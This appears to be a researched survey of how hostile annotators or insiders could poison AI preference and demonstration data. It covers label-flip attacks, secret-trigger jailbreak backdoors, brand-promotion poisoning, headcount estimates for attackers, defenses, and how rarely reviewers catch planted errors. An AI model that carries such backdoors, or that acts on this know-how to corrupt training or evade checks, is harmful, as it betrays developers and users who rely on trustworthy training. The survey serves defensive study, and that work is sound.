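Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tried to make a chatbot give longer answers by changing only the preference labels. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on harmlessness comparisons after flipping 5% of the labels. Their method, RankPoison, starts with the comparisons that the shorter answer won, uses a reward model trained on clean data to find pairs of similar quality, and flips those with the greatest difference in length. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

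| Training data | Average answer | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random, among pairs the shorter answer won | 74 tokens | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 86 tokens | 73% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the similar-quality rule | 116 tokens | 82% | 16.7% |

Two models with the same habits would each give the longer answer about half the time, so the random flips had little effect. Neither method worked with 1% of verdicts flipped. RankPoison needed about 3% to work.

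Any annotator could carry out the random version, which only requires noticing which answer is longer. An annotator may also be able to roughly copy RankPoison, because they can see whether two answers are about equally good and whether one is much longer. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

One tested attack targeted only questions that begin with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of these questions and to 54% of other prompts. Voters can't add a secret word to a prompt, but they can make their false votes depend on words users already type.

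*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks that promote or demote one particular answer. The attacks flip the labels on comparisons involving the answers most like the target. In a data set of about 30,000 records, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, was enough to make a LLaMA-7B reward model score the target above everything it was compared with. After reinforcement learning, the language model chose a target answer 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%, compared with less than 1% without an attack. These results come from a single run.

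This attack was easier because the data set has relatively few prompts and answers, so the same answer appears in many comparisons and false votes on it add up. In simulated robot control, where Wu and colleagues used different data, the attack's success rate only just passed 50% on two of three tasks with 10% of labels flipped. The attack is probably less of a threat to developers who generate new answers for each conversation than the 0.3% figure suggests. Three defenses left the attack on the language data about as effective as before: removing outliers, removing the comparisons that the reward model fitted worst, and adding random noise.

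Making a model harmful in general takes far more votes than a narrow attack does. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). Flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the votes had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. An attacker who can only vote therefore needs a narrow aim, such as one answer, one topic or one stylistic habit.

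### Ratings and rankings

Ratings usually give an attacker little more power than votes, because most developers keep only which answer the annotator preferred. If the developer averages the raw ratings instead, how far each false rating is from an honest one also matters, as in the attack on emotion scores by Fang and colleagues. They did not train a language model on the distorted averages.

A ranking produces more comparisons per task than a vote. An annotator who ranks four answers supplies six, and moving the worst answer to first place makes three of them false. All six concern the same prompt, so they probably teach the model less than six comparisons on different prompts would. The developer can check ratings and rankings, like votes, by giving the same task to a second annotator. An extreme lie is easier to spot in a rating than in a vote, since a 1 where everyone else gives a 6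 looks odder than an ordinary disagreement, but a shift from 5 to 6 would look normal.

### Votes on answers to the annotator's own prompt

For Anthropic's early harmlessness data, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a hostile annotator in that position, who adds a secret word to harmful requests and always votes for the more harmful answer. The annotator aims to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a user includes the word, then complies with any harmful request.

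The researchers edited Anthropic's data, about 42,500 comparisons, and trained Llama 2 models on it. When they poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, the reward model's accuracy at telling harmless answers from harmful ones fell from 75% to 44% on prompts that contained the secret word. On ordinary prompts it stayed as accurate as before, even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

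The language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, though less was enough when training ran longer or the attacker kept to one harmful topic. The attacker's influence is indirect because, during reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers that the attacker never sees. The 5% figure assumes that the developer uses the same prompts for both stages. Using different prompts for reinforcement learning would probably make the attack harder.

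Rando and Tramèr mention the simple safeguard of having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. An honest judge would vote for the harmless answer, so the secret trigger word would no longer be paired with harmful ones. Project Lily has a similar protection because its prompts come from real users, so a reviewer cannot plant a trigger in them. Searching the prompts for odd repeated words might also help, but the attack worked with triggers as short as a single symbol.

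### Why it matters which items an attacker corrupts

Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated the secret-word attack on the same Anthropic data, using DPO. They tested poisoning random comparisons against poisoning those where a model trained on clean data most strongly favored the correct answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a false verdict has the largest gradient on the latter.

GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model scored 2.3 when 0.5% of its comparisons were poisoned at random and 3.4 when the same share was poisoned selectively. Random poisoning had to reach 4% to produce a score of 3.4. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model, selective poisoning at 0.5% was somewhat less effective than random poisoning at 4%. Random poisoning required 4% to 5% with DPO, about as much as when training used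 a reward model, so the smaller share needed for selective poisoning seems to come from the choice of items and not from DPO alone.

Choosing which comparisons to poison does not always help an attacker. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned those with the largest gap between the harmless and harmful answers, the reward model was hardly worse than when they poisoned comparisons at random. Selection may therefore help more when the developer trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

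Kusaka and colleagues explain mathematically why two attacks of different sizes can have the same effect. Suppose the reward model scores answers as a weighted sum of fixed features. For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features and $\eta_i$ the share of votes for the first answer. The best weights $r$ then satisfy

$$\sum_i \eta_i\,d_i=\sum_i \sigma(r\cdot d_i)\,d_i.$$

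The votes appear only in the sum on the left, so two sets of votes with the same sum produce the same reward model. Suppose the first answer won four comparisons, and the feature difference in the fourth equals the sum of the feature differences in the other three. Flipping the fourth vote then has the same effect as flipping the other three.

Kusaka and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the smallest set of flips with the same sum. Starting from a 5% RankPoison attack, it cut the number of flips by 20% to 30% on a data set of 160,800 comparisons and by 8% to 13% on one of 73,907. On the larger set, the reduced attack still made answers longer, but by less than the original attack did. The program could not cut the number of flips on a data set of 3,820 comparisons, because the models had more features than there were training comparisons. On both larger sets, the reduction was smallest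 for the largest model. This fits their proof that adding more fixed features never lowers the number of flips an attack needs.

These methods require the attacker to see the whole data set, and RankPoison and the DPO attack also require a model trained on a clean copy of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a clean reward model is hard to obtain. A substitute model may not work either. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would therefore corrupt the wrong items. Wu and colleagues found that attacks weaken only gradually as the attacker sees less of the data, but they tested this on robot control and video games, not on language models.

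An annotator who labeled 4% of the 42,500 comparisons, the average share among the busiest workers in Anthropic's pool, would see only about eight of the 212 most influential ones. To flip 212 labels, they would have to flip an eighth of all their labels. If a second annotator judged the same answers, and honest annotators agreed 73% of the time, that flip rate would become detectable after about 540 overlapping comparisons.

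An annotator who votes on assigned pairs can only choose among those pairs. One who writes prompts can create comparisons where a false vote would be useful, and one who writes demonstrations also chooses the text the model learns to imitate. Only insiders could choose from the whole data set, unless the developer had published it.

Choosing which comparisons to mislabel also involves a trade-off between power and secrecy. Pathmanathan and colleagues selected the comparisons that a clean model separates most clearly, and many of these would probably be clear to a reviewer too. RankPoison uses only pairs of similar quality, where a false vote looks like an honest disagreement. This restriction reduced the extra length that the attack added by about 30 tokens per answer.

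### Whole comparisons and edited answers

Someone who can add records to a data set controls the prompt, both answers and which answer is marked as better. An ordinary annotator rarely has this access, but a vendor's employee or a contributor to a public data set might. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of access to make a model mention one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a positive or negative way.

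The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a set of 349,000 from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to an Anthropic set of 44,000 (4.6%). Google's PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned answers, which closely resembled the originals except that they mentioned the target. The researchers also added the poisoned answers to the demonstrations, where they made up 5.1% of the Reddit data and 2.3% of the Anthropic data. They did not choose prompts for their influence, so the attack relied on the content of the new text.

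The poisoned reward models scored answers that mentioned the target above the best original answers 80% to 95% of the time, and they were as accurate as clean models on ordinary comparisons. The language model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, then generated 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations of data set, target and sentiment, meaning that at least 10% of the top-scored answers mentioned the target as intended and the share was rising. Positive mentions were easier to produce than negative ones. In ten of the twelve positive cases, at least 95% of the answers mentioned the target whether or not it was relevant, which users of a chatbot would quickly notice.

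Baumgärtner and colleagues also estimate from the experiment that an attacker who could only vote, and so poisoned only the reward model, would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, if mentions were independent, at least one of 32 answers would contain the target 82% of the time, giving the reward model an answer it could score higher. At a rate of 0.1%, this would happen 3% of the time.

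Editing the winning answer, as Llama 3's annotators did, gives an annotator part of this power. A hostile annotator could add a favorable sentence to what becomes the top-ranked answer, creating a comparison much like the poisoned ones in *Best-of-Venom*. However, *Best-of-Venom* did not test edits, and its attacker controlled more of the data than an editor would. Edits are also easier to check, because the developer can compare them with the original to see exactly which words changed. Searching for brand names or political terms that appear only in edited versions would catch a clumsy attempt.

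### Critiques and scoring rubrics

How much influence an annotator gains by writing a critique depends on how the developer uses it. A critique that only helps reviewers understand a rating may not affect the model, but if the developer trains a model to write critiques, each one becomes a demonstration.

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, can influence training more than once. If a developer samples 32 answers to a prompt in each of three rounds and scores them all with the same rubric, one false criterion would affect 96 scores, while one false vote affects a single comparison. The damage would mostly stay with that prompt and similar ones, unless the developer reused the rubric elsewhere.

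Rubrics have the advantage that a second expert can read them. A developer could also use the rubric to grade a few answers of known quality and look for surprising scores. These checks would catch a rubric that rewards bad work overall but might miss one wrong criterion among twenty good ones, especially in a field where few reviewers are experts.

Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, and the label-flip research did not test critiques or rubrics, so the estimates for these formats are based on how developers use them, not on measured attacks.

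### Complete demonstrations

Annotators who write demonstrations can write the behavior they want themselves, without waiting for the model to produce it. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) found that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase, such as a politician's name, as negative across many tasks that were not in the poisoned data. The same number could also make the model produce useless output whenever the phrase appeared. Larger models were more vulnerable. Filtering the training data gave only moderate protection and lowered accuracy.

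One person could write 100 demonstrations, but at several hours each, as in Katya's project, it would take weeks. The researchers optimized the text of their examples by computer, so an annotator working by hand might need more than 100.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which the poisoned examples were ordinary answers with a left- or right-wing slant. Between 100 and 500 of them were enough to shift the model, and the slant spread to subjects they did not cover. These answers are closer to what a partisan annotator would write, and a reviewer could not easily reject them because each could pass for a sincere opinion. The review also covers an attack that changes only the instruction, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong.

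*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) trained models to promote products, using poisoned answers written by another language model. An annotator who already uses a chatbot to write demonstrations could produce slanted ones just as easily.

Later training can undo some of this. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained language models on poisoned demonstrations and comparisons, then had a clean reward model choose among their answers. The reward model rarely chose answers that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. They conclude that developers should get comparisons and demonstrations from different sources, or at least get the comparisons from a source they trust. Separate sources would protect a developer from a single bad vendor, provided the vendors don't share annotators.

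### The formats compared

The attacks had different aims and used different measures, so the table gives only a rough order. Its shares are also a poor guide to the number of people required, which depends on how the developer divides the work. The experiments on votes and whole comparisons used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and their results conflict on whether size matters. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, while Wan and colleagues found larger models easier to poison. The proof by Kusaka and colleagues suggests that larger models are harder to poison with false votes.

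| Task | What the annotator controls | Main check | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on two given answers | One bit | Second vote, gold questions | With the whole data set visible, 0.3% of votes promoted one answer in a reward model (Wu and colleagues). With random flips, 5% slightly lengthened answers (Wang and colleagues). |
| Rating or ranking | A few bits, or several comparisons at once | Second rating, median of ratings | Four hostile workers shifted averages by about 5% of the scale (Fang and colleagues). No language model trained on the ratings. |
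| Vote on answers to own prompt | The prompt and one bit | A different person votes | About 5% for a backdoor without seeing other data (Rando and Tramèr), or 0.5% with chosen items (Pathmanathan and colleagues) |
| Edit of the winning answer | Part of the top-ranked text | Comparison with the original | Not tested directly. The nearest case is whole comparisons, in the next row. |
| Whole comparison, added by an insider or data publisher | Prompt, both answers and verdict | Separate sources for comparisons and demonstrations | 1% to 5% succeeded in 18 of 24 cases (Baumgärtner and colleagues) |
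| Critique | Text whose influence depends on its use | Second reader | Not tested in these experiments |
| Scoring rubric | The scores of every answer to a prompt | Second expert, trial grading | Not tested in these experiments |
| Complete demonstration | Every word the model imitates, and often the prompt | Reviewer, filtering, later training on comparisons from another source | 100 examples (Wan and colleagues) |

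## How many annotators it takes to shift a model

To convert a share of poisoned data into a number of annotators, a developer needs to know how much work each annotator does. In a pool of 40 annotators who do equal amounts, each supplies 2.5% of the data, so two of them supply 5%. In a pool of 1,000 where 200 people do 80% of the work, each of those 200 supplies 0.4%, so 13 of them could supply 5%. It would take 200 of the other 800 to supply as much.

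Published figures suggest that annotators often contribute unequal amounts of data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. After each turn, the annotators picked the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic trained its harmlessness reward model on some of these comparisons. About 50 of the annotators produced about 80% of the conversations, an average of 1.6% each.

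Written questions can come from even fewer people. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three data sets that crowdworkers wrote to test language understanding. One of the 84 writers of OpenBookQA produced 24% of it, and five of the 132 writers of CommonsenseQA produced about 70%. In MNLI, a much larger set with 380 writers, the most prolific writer still produced almost 10%.

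The table shows how many hostile annotators it takes to reach a given poison share. The counts for the uneven pools are based on attackers who are among the busy annotators and who each do an average amount of work for that group.

| Pool | Work per busy annotator | 5% poison, every label false | 5% poison, one label in five false | 0.5% poison, every label false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, equal work | 2.5% | 2 | 10 | 1 |
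| About 20 people do 80% (Anthropic's main pool) | 4% | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| About 50 of 324 people do 80% (Ganguli and colleagues) | 1.6% | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 200 of 1,000 people do 80% | 0.4% | 13 | 63 | 2 |
| 10,000 people, equal work | 0.01% | 500 | 2,500 | 50 |

An annotator who falsifies every label is easy to catch, so the fourth column is more realistic for an attacker who wants to avoid detection. By that column's figures, a backdoor like the one Rando and Tramèr tested, which needed about 5% of the comparisons, would require about 16 of Anthropic's busiest red-teamers.

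If nobody caps the work, one attacker can also do the work of several by putting in more hours. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, earning $7.50 to $9.50 for every five. The harmlessness model was trained on 17,739 conversations, so one person could have produced 5% of them in about 89 hours and earned roughly $1,300 to $1,700. It would have taken longer than that because the platform assigned workers to different chatbots at random, and only conversations with one of the chatbots went into that training set.

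### How the effect grows with the poison share

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same eight attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In four scenarios they poisoned 3% of the comparisons, so that the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the prompt ended with a short trigger sentence. In the other four they poisoned 5%, to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions after the same sentence. They trained the models with DPO.

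The same share of poisoned data affected models very differently. Averaged over the four targets, the rate of target mentions after the trigger rose by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Size didn't explain the difference. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the rise was 8 points in the smallest model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the largest. The larger Yi-1.5 model was slightly less affected than the smaller one. The choice of trigger mattered just as much. With 3% poison, the rate at which Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla rose by 6 points when the trigger was the usual sentence and by 97 points when it was a single out-of-place word.

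Fu and colleagues also varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose in a roughly straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

$$\ln f = 143\,r - 7.4,$$

where $f$ is the fraction of answers that mention the target and $r$ is the poison share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but this equation points the other way. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by about four, so the first few additions do very little:

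| Poison share | Predicted answers mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

In a pool of 40 annotators who contribute equally, one attacker would raise the rate to about 2% and a second would raise it to 79%. The fit is too rough to trust at that level of detail. It predicts that Qwen-1.5-14B would mention Tesla in about 6% of answers when 3% of the data is poisoned, but the main experiment measured a rise of 65 percentage points.

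Attackers who want a general decline in quality need to control a much larger share of the labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the winner and loser in 0% to 50% of Anthropic's comparisons and trained reward models on the results. The reward margin is how much higher a model scores the better answer than the worse one, on average. It halved when 16% of the labels were false for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were false for one with 2 billion. If 40 annotators each labeled the same number of comparisons, about seven would have to reverse every verdict to halve the smaller model's margin, and about 13 to halve the larger model's.

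Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, fell only slightly when the share of swapped labels was small. With 10% of labels swapped, it fell by 0.9 percentage points, although the model changed its preference on 11% of pairs. Accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, and a small share of false labels usually shrinks the better answer's lead without reversing it.

Wu then tested whether the weaker signal affects the quality of the answers a reward model selects. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the selection. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption grew, and at 50% the selected answers were no better than random ones. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as it had more answers to choose from,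 so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Statistical comparison with models trained on clean data revealed the damage even at 10% corruption, but a developer who suspects its annotators may have no clean data.

Wu found that, at a fixed share of 30%, swapping the closest pairs did far more damage than swapping the clearest ones. But Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning clear pairs worked better for planting a backdoor. The two experiments differ in aim, training method and share, so neither shows which pairs matter most in general. Wu's finding is more troubling for quality control, because a false vote on a close pair looks like honest disagreement.

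Annotators may not notice if someone else changes their verdicts. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two answers. In a fifth of the trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. A developer who suspected tampering at a vendor would therefore learn little by asking annotators to confirm their recorded choices.

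### Whether the number or the share matters

In both of these experiments the number of poisoned comparisons rose with their share of the data, so the results cannot show which of the two determines the effect. This matters to developers because collecting more honest data lowers the share of poisoned comparisons but not their number. It is therefore a defense only if the share determines the effect.

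In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. Some of the documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

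Annotators contribute little to pretraining text, which comes mostly from the public web. The same researchers also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses demonstrations, and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave the same result.

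If this holds for annotators' demonstrations in general, hiring more people would not reduce the harm one saboteur can do. A contractor who writes 200 poisoned examples would be as dangerous in a pool of 10,000 annotators as in a pool of 40, provided reviewers miss the examples in both.

Theoretical work on preference data gives a different answer. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) calculates how many comparisons an attacker must add to an existing data set to make the trained model behave almost exactly like a target model. It assumes the attacker knows all the data and the training method and can construct any comparison. Even so, the required number grows in proportion to the size of the original data set, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), so the attacker needs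 a roughly constant share of the data.

Yang and colleagues proved a related lower limit for an attacker who can only flip existing labels. Their proof covers DPO for simple models that score an answer as a weighted sum of features. Let $g$ be the combined pull that all the honest comparisons would exert on the model if it had already reached the attacker's target. Flipping one label changes that pull by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting of the training method, so the attacker needs at least

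$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips to hold the model there. Suppose a data set has 100,000 comparisons and they exert an average pull of $0.1\beta$ in the same direction. The total is $10{,}000\beta$, and the attacker needs at least 5,000 flips, or 5% of the data. Doubling the data set doubles the number.

The formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues found the opposite. Honest data resist an attack only if they bear on the behavior the attacker wants to change. If only 500 of the 100,000 comparisons do, and they exert the same average pull, the total is $50\beta$ and the minimum falls to 25 flips. Honest examples don't contain a secret trigger, so adding more of them provides almost no resistance to an attack that uses one. But an attacker who wants longer answers everywhere has to outweigh every honest vote for a short one. If this explanation is right, an attack depends on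 the attacker's share of the relevant data, not of all the data, and a partisan with a narrow topic falls somewhere between the two cases. Nobody appears to have tested this by varying the number of false comparisons and the size of the data set separately.

The minimum also doesn't guarantee that 25 flips would work, and the proof assumes fixed features, which large neural networks do not have.

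### Training methods that limit the damage

A developer can also change the training method so that a given number of false labels does less harm. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes dropping the comparisons whose labels, if flipped, would move the model furthest. In the simple models covered by its theory, these are the pairs whose two answers differ most in their features. The size of that difference doesn't depend on which answer is labeled the winner, so an attacker cannot evade the filter by flipping labels. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the risky ones less weight.

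The method drops data without trying to identify false labels, and most of what it drops will be honest. Its guarantee accounts for the error from discarding honest data, which grows with the share removed, and for the effect of any flipped labels that remain. The developer also has to set an upper limit on the number of false labels, which the headcounts above could provide. If two hostile people in a pool of 40 is the worst plausible case, the limit is 5% of the data. If everyone is honest, removing that much would sacrifice a lot of good data for no benefit. In experiments on three preference data sets, the strict version was most useful when the attacker concentrated on high-impact pairs.

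Some systems collect feedback while the model is learning. For this setting, Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give less weight to comparisons about which the current estimate is most uncertain, because a false label has the greatest influence there. They prove that the part of the total loss caused by corruption grows in proportion to the number of flipped labels and, to leading order, does not grow with the amount of honest feedback. The same number of false labels therefore adds less loss per round when there are more rounds, which suggests that the share of false labels matters more than their number. The guarantee is weaker when a developer cares about rare bad outcomes. For the worst 5% of outcomes, the corruption term is 20 times as large as for the average.

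Robustness to careless annotators does not protect against saboteurs. Fu and colleagues tested several training methods on Llama-2-7B. rDPO, which is designed for noisy labels, reduced the average success of the attacks only from 30 to 29 points, while IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, reduced it to 23.

### Traces that ordinary annotators leave

Annotators can shape a model without trying to. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the three data sets that a few writers dominated. They first tested whether it could identify who had written each question. It identified the five busiest writers on CommonsenseQA well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Its scores stayed below 0.5 on MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly.

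They then tested the model on questions by writers absent from the training set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower than on a random set of questions. Moving 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training set raised accuracy on that writer's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. This gain means the questions had not been too hard, so the model must have learned something about how that person wrote. The effect was marginal on MNLI, which fits the idea that a large data set shared evenly among writers reduces the influence of individual habits.

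The writers did not intend these effects, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so the study provides little evidence about how much a determined person could change a modern chatbot. It does suggest a defense. If software can recognize a writer by style, a developer could look for several accounts that write alike, or for one account whose style changes abruptly. This would not work for comparisons, because annotators who only choose between responses leave no writing to analyze.

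Habits that many annotators share can carry over to the finished model. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied why chatbots overuse words such as "delve". They simulated preference collection and found that participants systematically favored versions of a text that contained certain words. No one coordinated these votes. A taste shared across the pool pushes every comparison slightly the same way, which a few annotators could not do.

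### Votes on a public leaderboard

A small number of false votes can matter when the target is narrow enough, as on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker who could identify with more than 95% accuracy which chatbot had written an answer, using only the text, and who always voted for or against one chatbot. Roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and got a similar effect by adding hundreds of new ones, less than 0.06% of the total.

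Such a small share can change the rankings because neighboring chatbots have almost equal scores. Training is less sensitive, since a slightly different reward score does not usually change an answer. Attacking Arena is also easier because anyone can visit the site, whereas a paid annotator has to get hired and then judge whatever the platform assigns. The website's operators and the researchers who ran the first simulation worked together on countermeasures, including login requirements and tests to block bots.

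### From the experiments to a production model

The headcounts above apply to one pool, but a developer may combine several. If a vendor's 40 annotators supply a quarter of the comparisons, two hostile members control 1.25% of the total, and it would take eight to control 5%. Adding answers written and judged by other models reduces the human share further. Mixing in other data helps against an attack that depends on its share of the data, but barely helps if a fixed number of examples is enough.

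A developer that discards half of its data at random halves the number of false labels but leaves their share of the data unchanged. A quality filter could even raise that share if a careful attacker's work scores better than the average annotator's.

The experiments also tend to stop soon after the model is poisoned, while a production model goes through further rounds of training. Souly and colleagues continued training one group of poisoned models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier data, but the researchers could not explain the pattern from three cases.

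Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. One study they cite found that gibberish backdoors survived later fine-tuning, but in models with at most 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, though its researchers had not planted them during pretraining. Souly and colleagues consider contractor infiltration possible but note that its practical feasibility has been studied less than tampering with web text.

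## Can reviewers find errors planted by experts?

An annotator who plants a few hundred bad demonstrations succeeds only if reviewers let them through. A reviewer can often spot a wrong answer to an everyday question just by reading it. But a proof, a program, a diagnosis or a legal opinion can be wrong in ways that only another specialist would notice, and sometimes only after redoing the work.

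### Why specialist answers are hard to check

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors reviewed short programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors came from the pool that trains ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. A typical review still took about 50 minutes, and some reviewers did not know the software libraries involved.

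In mathematics, checking can take days. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that the research organization Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians to test AI systems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) write in *FrontierMath* that a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the hardest problems and said that they were not really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

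If a vendor employs only one specialist in a field, nobody else in its pool can check that person's work. A reviewer from a neighboring field can judge whether an argument looks competent, but an expert saboteur will make a flawed argument look competent.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes. In 1998, Baxt and colleagues put 10 major and 13 minor errors into a manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors. In a test from the same year, described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper. Reviewers found two on average, and none found more than five.

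Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers at the *BMJ* in three groups. During the study, one group received face-to-face training, one a self-taught package and one no training. Each of the three test papers contained nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, and between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, or about 30%, even though two of the three groups received training.

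Individual reviewers varied widely. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in several such studies no reviewer found every error and some found none. Reviewers also miss many flaws that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials.

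These averages may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough errors to reject a paper has little reason to list more. In the test by Baxt and colleagues, only about 7% of reviewers recommended accepting the manuscript. A developer only needs reviewers to reject a bad answer, not to list all its faults. An answer with 23 errors would therefore have little chance of passing, though a single error could easily get through.

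### Hidden bugs and AI critics

OpenAI's experiment came closer to sabotage because the people who hid the errors were annotators. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors then tested each bug against an AI critic, a model that reads an answer and comments on its faults. They were supposed to confirm that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

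Other contractors reviewed the altered code. They could run it and look things up, but they caught far fewer bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They think gaps in the reviewers' knowledge mattered less, and the difficulty of the bugs mattered least.

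The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly, and larger ones did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without CriticGPT, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

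The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, it would have led contractors to downgrade 6% of the total, the same as the other figure. People who have just read a critique may also be inclined to agree with it.

CriticGPT reported trivial or nonexistent problems much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its comments wrote reviews about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer false alarms. But critics did not significantly help contractors on hard programming-contest problems, where they had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions and could not run the code.

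OpenAI later said on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer reviewing software can read a whole code repository and run the code. GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms, but developers still have to balance catching more bugs against raising fewer false alarms. These results don't measure how well it finds bugs that somebody hid on purpose.

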